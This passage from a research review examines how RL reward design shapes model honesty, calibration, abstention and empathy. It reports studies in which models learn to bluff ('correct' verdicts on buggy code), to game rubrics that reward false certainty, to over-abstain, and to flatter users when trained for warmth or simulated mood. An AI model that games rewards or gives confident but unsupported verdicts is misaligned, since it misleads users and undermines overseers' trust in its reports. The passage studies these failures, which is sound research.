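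Shi and colleagues also report that the repaired model declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, and they take this as a sign that it learned the limits of its knowledge. But the answerable questions they tested were all mathematics, so a model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would get the same result.

### Newer models

The models in those 2025 studies are now several generations old, but some newer ones still show the pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline robot instructions that they shouldn't carry out. More reasoning effort lowered abstention across OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, and model size made little difference.

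On factual recall, however, the leading models have improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions as zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, the best models scored only slightly above 0, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

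Much of that progress comes from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, and abstains or answers partially on the rest. Heavy post-training therefore doesn't have to destroy abstention, although these figures don't show which part of the training preserved or restored it.

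A high abstention rate can also be weak evidence that a model abstains when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. A second version replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. With the correct answer available, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% between models. Some of these abstentions may have been honest, since a model that has never encountered an obscure finding is right to decline. But removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

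### Rubrics that pay for false certainty

With a right-or-wrong reward, an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. A rubric can be worse and score a false answer higher than an honest one. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 tasks that push for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. For each task, they recorded which claims an honest answer may and may not make. A language model wrote a rubric after seeing only the task and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer against the rubric. In a separate step, Opus 5 checked the answer against the record of permitted claims.

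One task asks for a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. The rubric gave 15 points for a percentage with one decimal place, 15 for avoiding any language of uncertainty, and 20 for the figure 0.0%, with the lack of trials as the justification. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer that explained why the probability couldn't be estimated from the documents scored 36.

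Graders would readily agree on whether an answer contains a percentage and no hedging, so these two criteria are objective. But they reward an answer for looking justified, whether or not its conclusion is.

When eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on the model. Stronger models generally wrote safer rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Asking the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, but the three models given this instruction still failed on 22%, 36% and 49% of the hard tasks. Rubrics that followed the record of permitted claims failed on none of the 45.

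The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed, and the rate was 33%, 67% or 76%. They didn't train a policy on these rubrics. The dishonest answers were found by a capable attacker who could read the rubric, and a policy that never sees it might take a long time to find them. But whenever a policy produced such an answer alongside an honest one that scored lower, GRPO would favour the dishonest one.

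### Scoring confidence over many answers

However, a program can check calibration well if it looks at enough answers. Proper scoring rules are formulas that give honest statements of confidence the best score on average.

Damani and colleagues built one into the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

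$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard proper scoring rule. A right answer with confidence $q$ earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, since it falls by the square of the gap between stated confidence and the true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it says 60%, 0.27 if it says 30%, and 0.20 if it says 100%. When the model is honest about its confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

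The formula also rewards identifying which answers are less likely to be right. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Reporting 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.36 on average. Reporting 90% for the first group and 30% for the second earns $(0.81+0.09)/2=0.45$.

Some proper scoring rules fail here. With the logarithmic rule, another standard choice, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. It could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it, which earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

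The method worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary RLVR, and its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37. On the six other datasets, its calibration error was 0.21, about half that of the original model but still large.

Ma and colleagues later applied this reward to Qwen3-8B and found that calibration improved but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell below that of plain GRPO. They trace this to a conflict in the updates. If confident responses are more often right, an update that raises accuracy tends to raise confidence too, but an overconfident model needs its confidence lowered. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which concerns the best possible policy and not the steps towards it. Their own method gives separate rewards to the words of the solution and the words that state the confidence. Across five mathematics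 tests, it matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced calibration error to 0.128, from 0.435 for the untrained model.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that models that write their confidence as text tend to settle on only a handful of confidence levels. Its method instead calculates confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens, and the paper reports that accuracy and calibration improve together.

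### Paying for "I don't know"

Other designers reward abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward $r$ for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if $2p-1>r$, which means the probability $p$ of being right must exceed $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four possible answers.

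| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if chance exceeds | Granite (2 billion parameters): right / wrong / abstains | Qwen (4 billion parameters): right / wrong / abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The formula predicts much of this. At −0.5 the threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess among four options, and neither model ever abstained. Granite was right about 47% of the time before training. A model with only a rough sense of which of its answers are right should abstain on most questions once the threshold passes its average accuracy, and Granite did. Qwen started out more accurate, at 67.5%. Training at the highest setting cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers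 also fell, to 48%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the incentive did not make Granite abstain more often. The model almost never said "I don't know" to begin with, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a reply that the model doesn't produce. Jha and colleagues first had to teach it to abstain by imitation.

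A bare "I don't know" isn't much help to the person asking. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain from unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. On these questions, the model earned 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a judging model found that its explanation matched a reference. On answerable questions, it lost a point for abstaining. After training, the model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and both abstained and gave a correct explanation on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. It wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%.

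That small loss is measured against the untrained model. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, against 57.2% for the full method, and wrongly declined only 0.5%. Removing the extra reward for explanations lowered correct explanations only from 55.1% to 50.2%, a smaller effect than the headline result suggests. Without the earlier imitation stage, the figure was 8.5%, so the model seems to have learned to explain its doubts mainly from examples.

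### Doubts that a number doesn't convey

A scoring rule rewards the right number, whatever the reasons behind it. If the patient with the thyroid lump hears "I'm 80% sure it's harmless", the missing 20% might reflect a blurred scan, a test nobody has done yet or a real disagreement among specialists. The patient can act on the first two. *Abstain-R1* comes closest to rewarding reasons, but it needs a reference explanation for every unanswerable question, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may not recognise every valid explanation.

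The scores also give the same weight to doubts that matter to the user and doubts that don't. Under the Brier score, a ten-point error receives the same penalty whether it concerns the chance of cancer or the day the results will arrive. Kalai and colleagues recognise that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. A reply that attached an accurate percentage to each of its twenty claims would be honest, but a frightened reader might not find the one that matters, and choosing which doubt to mention first is partly a matter of tact.

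Above all, every one of these rewards needs an answer key to set the value of $c$. Jha and colleagues needed the correct answers to their exam questions, and Shi and colleagues and Liang and colleagues had to know which training questions were unanswerable. Some questions, such as those in forecasting contests, get a key later, when the outcome is known. Others never get one, such as whether a historical argument is sound or whether a patient would be happier without surgery. For those, developers have to hope that calibration learned elsewhere carries over. The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, against 0.03 on familiar ones, suggests that it does so only partly, and *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that earlier calibration training still left models highly confident in wrong answers outside the training domain. Researchers could measure those failures only because the unfamiliar questions also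 had answer keys.

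## Verdicts that a checker can refute but not confirm

The rewards for calibration and abstention all needed an answer key. Some questions have only a partial one, which can confirm one verdict but not the other. Tests, for example, can prove that a program is buggy but not that it is correct. A reward for judging programs can therefore require evidence for the verdict "buggy", but it must either accept "correct" without evidence or rely on tests that miss some bugs.

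In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had two small models write programs for three sets of problems. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those that passed. The tests caught 82% to 91% of the wrong programs, but on the hardest set so few programs were right that wrong ones still made up most of those that passed.

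In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when a reward of this kind leads a model to give up looking for bugs. They define a bluff as a verdict of "correct" on a buggy program, and an attempt as a verdict of "buggy" with an input meant to prove it.

### Three tasks with one unchecked verdict

In the code task, half of the items are correct solutions to short Python exercises and half are copies with one small change that breaks them, such as $n-2$ in place of $n-1$. The model answers "correct" without justification, or "buggy" with one call to the function. A checker runs that call on the original and on the item, and accepts the call if the original works and the item does something different. The reward is $b$ for answering "correct", whether or not the program is correct, $r$ for an accepted counterexample, and zero otherwise.

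The main task uses logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules about 20 statements, and the question is whether a goal follows from them. A proof can confirm "yes", and a complete list of everything that does follow can confirm "no". Bottman and Oblomkov could therefore have rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence. Instead, they gave an unproved "yes" a reward of $b$ so that it would stand in for "correct" in the code task, while they kept an exact checker and an unlimited supply of puzzles.

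The third task is school mathematics, where the model can answer or say "I don't know". The safe verdict is "I don't know", and the model bluffs if it says this about a problem it can solve.

The last quantity, $p$, is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, measured before reinforcement learning. It was 0.77 for puzzles with proofs two levels deep, 0.66 for puzzles with proofs three levels deep, and between 0.70 and 0.74 on the other tasks. In these experiments, "honesty" means only how often the model avoids the unchecked verdict when that verdict would be a bluff.

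### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

On a buggy program, a bluff earns $b$ for certain and an attempt earns $pr$ on average. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts. Subtracting the group's average gives these expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

Whatever the mix, training favours attempts over bluffs when $pr > b$, so honesty survives. When $pr < b$, it favours bluffs.

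Suppose $p=0.66$ and $b=1$. If $r$ is also 1, the ratio is 0.66. A group with four bluffs and four attempts then has an average score of 0.83, so each bluff has an advantage of +0.17 and attempts average −0.17, because a successful attempt scores no more than a bluff and a failed one scores zero. If $r$ is 1.8, an attempt scores 1.19 on average, which is also the ratio. Attempts now have an average advantage of about +0.09 and bluffs −0.09. The break-even value of $r$ is $1/0.66$, or about 1.52. So a designer who rewards the two verdicts equally is training the model to bluff, even though equal rewards might look neutral.

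For the mathematics task, the same comparison reduces to the confidence threshold for abstaining under a penalty. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar boundary for a small network that could solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. A method closely related to GRPO learned a useful policy when the reward for retreating was below the network's success rate. When that reward was 0.4, both this method and GRPO soon produced a network that always retreated.

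The rule assumes that training only subtracts the group's average. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that also dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would lower the threshold on the two-level puzzles to about $pr/b=0.77$, but they didn't train a model that way.

### The pull of the correct programs

The simple rule covers only buggy programs. The training set also contains correct programs, for which training should encourage the verdict "correct". Because the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, some of that encouragement carries over to the buggy ones.

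Let $h$ be the probability that the model calls a particular program buggy. The average push that a group gives to the verdict is proportional to $h(1-h)$ times the difference in expected pay between "buggy" and "correct". The factor $h(1-h)$ is largest when the model is undecided. It is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, since the group then has no other verdict to compare. Let $W_t$ be the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy programs and $W_o$ the sum over the correct ones. A training step then raises honesty if

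$$W_t(\tilde p\,r-b)-s\,W_o\,c>0$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model is undecided. On correct programs, $c$ is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one. The coupling $s$ compares how strongly updates on correct programs and updates on other buggy programs move the verdict on a buggy one. Dividing by $W_t b$ gives the fuller condition:

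$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{s\,W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}$$

For one code model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 before training, $s$ was 0.89 and $c$ equals $b$, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. With that much pull, the example with $r=1.8$ would at first move towards bluffing, since 1.19 is less than 1.92. But once the model calls nearly all correct programs correct, $W_o$ is close to zero, so the pull fades and the simple rule applies again.

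The derivation assumes very small steps and replaces the links between individual programs with averages. It gives the direction of a step, but not how fast honesty will change or whether attempts will last until the pull fades.

### Where honesty collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov counted a run as surviving if honesty was at least 60% at the last evaluation, and as collapsed if honesty was at most 20%. For each side of the threshold, the table gives the nearest ratio at which every run with a real checker had the same outcome.

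| Task | $p$ | All runs collapsed at $pr/b$ of | All runs survived at $pr/b$ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Puzzles, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, and the researchers fitted no constant to get this result. The result is weaker for code, where three runs at ratios of 1.25 and 1.6 started at about 65% and ended between 39% and 58%, although they were still recovering. Many of the entries also rest on a single run.

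Below the threshold, the damage could be nearly total. At a ratio of 0.60, reinforcement learning eroded the two-level model's honesty from 99% to 0% within 40 steps. On school mathematics, the harshest penalty led the model to say "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training.

### A real checker against a lottery

Some runs survived slightly below 1, which the simple rule doesn't predict if $p$ stays fixed. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave each attempt a reward of $r$ with probability $p$, whether or not the evidence was valid. At the start, both gave the same average reward, but only the checker rewarded better attempts more.

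At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the checker, to 6% in one of them, and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honesty or less. With the checker, the success rate of attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Very little of that rise came from the model avoiding hard puzzles. By the end of these runs, attempts in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than before, and the researchers attribute about 11 of those points to real improvement.

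They describe this as a race. Below the threshold, every mixed group makes attempts rarer, but the attempts that remain get better. If they get good enough before they disappear, honesty recovers. Otherwise the collapse is permanent, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model no longer produces. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine checked runs, five survived, two collapsed and two were undecided.

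Before running the three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers also recorded a forecast from a model of the race. It gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that the checked runs would still stay above the lottery runs. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended between 20% and 47%, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. So two graders that give the same average reward can have very different effects, depending on whether the reward tracks the quality of the evidence.

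### The early dip and the ceiling

The Qwen coder's runs show how the correct programs affect training. For the run in the last row of the table, the researchers removed those programs from the training set.

| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs called buggy, last evaluation | Correct programs called correct, last evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 66% | 80% |
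| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25, buggy programs only | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The run at a ratio of 1.25, which is above 1 but below $1+\kappa$, dipped as the fuller condition predicts. At step 30 the coder called no buggy program buggy, but honesty began to return after step 60. A developer who checked only at step 30 would have thought this run as hopeless as the one at 0.95. The dip was much milder on the two-level puzzles, where runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering.

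Without correct programs in training there was no dip, but nothing kept the model using the verdict "correct". After 30 steps it called every program buggy, which counts as perfect honesty by the narrow definition.

Too high a payoff does similar harm even when correct programs are present. The push towards "buggy" carries over to them, and it prevails once the weighted ratio passes a ceiling of $1+\kappa/(s s')$, where $s'$ is the coupling in the other direction, from buggy programs to correct ones. From measurements made before training, Bottman and Oblomkov put the ceiling for both code models at a $pr/b$ of roughly 2.15 to 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models still recognised correct programs about as well as before. At 3, the coder wrongly called 55% of correct programs buggy, and Phi 48%. These results fit the prediction, but with one run per model at each ratio, they can't locate the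 ceiling precisely. The dip ends near 2.1, so almost no ratio would let the code models avoid both problems from the start.

Program repair shows a similar tendency in larger models. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix buggy programs and rewarded them only for passing tests. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, a 4-billion-parameter model left 19% of them alone, down from 31% before training, and a 27-billion-parameter model left 27% alone, also down from 31%. Adding a second checkable criterion to the reward, how many of the edited lines were needed, raised the figures to 48% and 46%, even though training still included no correct programs.

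### Paying generously and then cutting

The race and the dip suggest a schedule for the ratio $r/b$. A developer first trains with a real checker at a high ratio, so that attempts improve and the verdicts on the other items settle. The developer then lowers the ratio once the model's current success rate $p_t$ is high enough that $p_t r/b>1$ at the lower value.

On the two-level puzzles, the researchers trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, still calculated with the original $p$. The model's success rate had risen to 0.87 by then, so the actual ratio was 1.06, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. When they used a lottery instead of the checker for the first 100 steps, the success rate didn't rise, and after the same cut honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%.

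The three-level puzzles were a harder test. A training phase that rewarded only valid evidence raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, which at $r/b=1.39$ raised the ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. Three runs starting from the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout, whereas the original model fell to between 4% and 15% at the same $r/b$.

All three runs began from the same improved model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase works. The researchers didn't test the schedule on code, and the version that rewards only valid evidence probably wouldn't work there. With no reward for saying "correct", the model could get a reward only by saying "buggy", and nothing would discourage it from saying that about correct programs.

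### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that answers "yes" to every puzzle might have lost the ability to tell which goals follow from the rules, or its answers might just no longer reflect that ability. Bottman and Oblomkov looked for the distinction in the models' internal activations with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, where it was 99% accurate, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

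The probe still ranked a puzzle whose goal follows above one whose goal doesn't 92% to 99% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But its scores for all the puzzles with the answer "no" had shifted towards "yes", so with its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of them, just as the models did in their answers.

This suggests that training eroded the behaviour but not the underlying knowledge. Later training might therefore restore honest verdicts without reteaching the logic. More of the same training might not be enough, because a fully collapsed model produces almost no attempts that training could reinforce. A developer might first have to show the model examples of honest verdicts. The probe can't show that the model uses the distinction when it answers, or that it intends to deceive anyone. The researchers used the probe only on the puzzles, so it is unknown whether the collapsed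 code models could still recognise bugs.

### Larger models and real test suites

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps per run. They also designed the rewards to isolate the problem. Hidden tests could have exposed every buggy program in the code task, but the reward didn't use them, so each bug represented one that real tests would miss. If a test suite caught 85% of buggy programs, a bluff would earn only $0.15b$ on average, and by the simple rule a much smaller $r$ would be enough. But the remaining bugs would probably be the subtle ones, and the model's own attempts would fail more often on those.

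A larger model also tended to guess when guessing was rewarded. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge programs. In one run, 85% of the training programs were faulty, and they rewarded the model only for agreeing with the official verdict. The reward rose while accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model nearly stopped running tests. Its unsupported guess was "faulty", the opposite of the bluff in Bottman and Oblomkov's code task.

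Deng and colleagues then gave a reward of only 0.05 for a rejection without a counterexample and reserved most of the reward for a working one. Accuracy on a new benchmark rose from 71% to 87%. They also tried penalising the model for accepting faulty programs, which had a drawback similar to the ceiling's. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the model accepted only 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%.

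Xu and colleagues avoid rewarding unconfirmed passes. Their method makes refuted answers less likely and never directly reinforces an answer that passed. The passes only determine how strongly it penalizes the failures, and it does nothing if every answer to a prompt failed. On one set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a 50% chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 tries, compared with 44% after GRPO. But its first answer was right only 27% of the time, compared with 37% after GRPO. The method therefore helps a developer who can generate many answers and has a good way to choose among them, but a user who sees a single answer is better off with GRPO, even though GRPO rewards some wrong programs.

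## Tact and empathy as training targets

No test can prove that a reply is tactless in the way that a failing test can prove that a program is wrong. Researchers who want to train for something like tact have mostly trained for empathy or warmth instead, which are easier to score.

Tact means saying what is true and needed in a way that fits the person and the moment. Politeness requires less, since a speaker can thank and apologise without knowing anything about the listener. Empathy is recognising what someone feels and responding to it, which a person can do while still giving bad advice. Warmth depends on the listener's impression. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as how far a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, so a speaker with bad intentions can still be warm. Flattery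 is saying what will please someone, whether or not it is true.

### Two replies with the same facts

Suppose a man writes that his father died of a heart attack last week. Two days earlier his father had chest pain, which they both put down to indigestion, and the man asks whether it was a warning. Here are two invented replies:

- **With condolences:** "I'm so sorry for your loss. Your feelings are valid. People often mistake this kind of pain for indigestion. It probably was a warning, and treatment at that point might have saved him."
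- **Without condolences:** "It probably was a warning. Treatment at that point might have saved him, but people often mistake this kind of pain for indigestion, just as you and he did."

A rubric that requires condolences and a sentence validating the user's feelings gives full marks to the reply with condolences and none to the plainer one. But the first reply ends on the thought that the father might have lived, while the plainer one uses the same facts to answer the guilt behind the question. Some readers would reasonably miss the condolences. Adding condolences and validation to the plainer reply would satisfy the rubric, but the rubric still wouldn't measure how either reply handles guilt. If a cardiologist asked the same question about a patient's file, both additions would be out of place.

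*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a 102-criterion test of health assistants, rewards empathy under one heading and requires "no presumptuous empathy" under another, so the judging model has to decide how much empathy a particular patient wants. One person's needs can also change. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on training models for emotional conversation, gives the example of a user who says they like enthusiastic replies but wants calm, practical help when under stress.

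### Does right-or-wrong training erode tact?

No published study seems to have measured tact itself in models before and after RLVR training. The claim that RLVR erodes tact is therefore less well supported than the claim that it erodes calibration, which researchers have measured in the same models before and after training.

The closest evidence concerns role-playing. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently a model stayed in an assigned character. RLVR on school mathematics lowered the score from 3.19 to 3.06. When the researchers added a randomly chosen persona to each training problem, the score rose to 3.41 and accuracy was no worse, even though the reward still depended only on the answer. The initial decline was small, and this is only indirect evidence about tact, since a model can stay in character and still be tactless.

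Oh and colleagues also offer a simple model of why an answer-only reward affects style. Let $\mu(s)$ be the chance that the original model gets a problem right when it writes in style $s$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The best policy then uses each style with probability

$$\pi^*(s)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\right]$$

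where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is how often the original model used it. Suppose a model starts out gentle half the time and terse half the time, and is right 60% of the time when gentle and 80% when terse. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the gentle share approaches $0.6/(0.6+0.8)$, or 43%. A slightly less accurate style becomes slightly rarer, and only a style that almost never produces right answers disappears. In the earlier thyroid example gentleness kept declining because nothing there penalised drift. Real training runs needn't stop at the optimum either, so the formula gives no guarantee that the loss will be mild.

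Rubrics could reward tact directly, but only 8% of HealthBench's criteria concern communication quality, and that figure probably overstates the attention to tact. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar et al., 2025) describes the category as covering whether a response is clear, well structured and suitably technical for its reader, and a cold reply can be all of those. However, some criteria that bear on tact may fall under other categories, such as context awareness.

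*CLR-voyance* uses the same five categories for its training rubrics and requires at least one criterion from each, so every rubric includes communication. But a criterion can be worth as little as one point while others are worth ten, so the other criteria can still outweigh communication.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the mood of a simulated user as the reward, instead of a list of criteria for empathy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to talk to users played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user has a personality, a backstory and a hidden wish, such as to get advice or simply to be heard. After every reply, the simulator reasons in writing about how this person would feel, updates a mood score between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The reward is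 the final score divided by 100.

The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply and trained with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO modifies.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final mood, emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Support conversations ending with mood below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average final mood, everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
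| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

With GRPO, the average mood in support conversations reached 72.0. A separate model judge rated the trained models on five scales of five points each, much like those used to grade communication in clinical exams. Two of the scales come close to measuring tact. They assess whether a model adapts its style as the user's needs change and whether it moves from listening to problem-solving at a good moment. Models trained with the standard simulator improved on all five scales. The best model still rarely gave advice, but its advice went from lowering the simulated user's mood by about 4 points on average to raising it. This suggests that the model had learned something about when to offer advice.

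### What "verifiable" means here

A simulated mood score can't be checked against a correct answer that exists independently of any model, as a mathematics solution can, because there is no real person whose feelings could prove the score wrong. Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because each change in mood follows from written reasoning about the user's personality and goals. A developer can inspect that reasoning, but it may still be bad.

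The paper does cite evidence that scores from the underlying simulator, SAGE, correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which supports using SAGE as a test. Training requires a more accurate simulator than testing does, because the policy adapts to the simulator's errors. By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in both training and evaluation, so part of the rise to 79.2 may come from the policy learning which responses DeepSeek-V3 rates highly.

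The reward also doesn't check whether the model's replies are true. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants agreement that they did nothing wrong, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. Either can improve the user's mood even when it is undeserved. But in 132 scenarios the user wants critical analysis or help with self-reflection, so constant flattery wouldn't be the best strategy. The reward also doesn't cover what happens after the conversation, and the user's satisfaction when it ends may be a poor predictor of whether the advice will help later.

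Wang and colleagues trained a model with a stricter simulator, whose users revealed less and responded well only to replies that addressed their hidden wish. The model averaged 66.4 on the ordinary test, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with ordinary users, and also did worse on a test with the stricter users. The researchers suspect that it received too little positive feedback to learn from. The ordinary users were easier to learn from partly because general encouragement could please them even when it did not address what they wanted.

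Later work gives better evidence that the method improves conversations. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied RLVER to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in three runs. The average final mood rose from 53.9 to 72.0. Three people who didn't know which system had produced each conversation rated the quality of support from 0 to 4, and their average rose from 2.3 to 3.0. The researchers' own variant, which concentrates training on the kinds of simulated user that the policy satisfies about half the time, reached an average mood of 79.2 and a human rating of 3.5.

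Their results also show that a gain with one simulator can fail to carry over to a separate test. In one comparison, they trained with 24 patterns of user behaviour without adjusting how often each appeared. The final mood rose to 69.4 and the human rating to 2.7, but the score on EIBench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, fell from −22.4 to −40.6.

Wei and colleagues also describe a conversation with a simulated illustrator whose partner belittles her work. The model trained with plain RLVER agreed with her angriest remarks and insulted the partner, and her mood fell from 40 to 10. They chose this example to show the advantage of their own method, so it is not evidence of how often RLVER fails in this way. It does show that the trained model could offer agreement in place of empathy and that the simulator could penalise it for doing so.

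### When warmth stands in for tact

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of training models for warmth by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT to sound warmer while keeping the facts the same. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists the instructions, which include validating the user's feelings, saying "we" and writing as if to a trusted friend. The researchers applied these instructions to all kinds of conversation, including technical questions. The result was warmth without much regard for the occasion, which is quite different from tact.

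They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on broad knowledge and mathematics tests mostly did not fall, so a developer who ran only those tests might not notice the problem.

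Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, but this control is good evidence that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the loss.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study lacked a more important control: training on the same kind of conversations with the original replies unchanged. They ran that comparison on three models with about 8 billion parameters each, and the table averages the results across the models.

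| Test | Original model | Trained on unaltered replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
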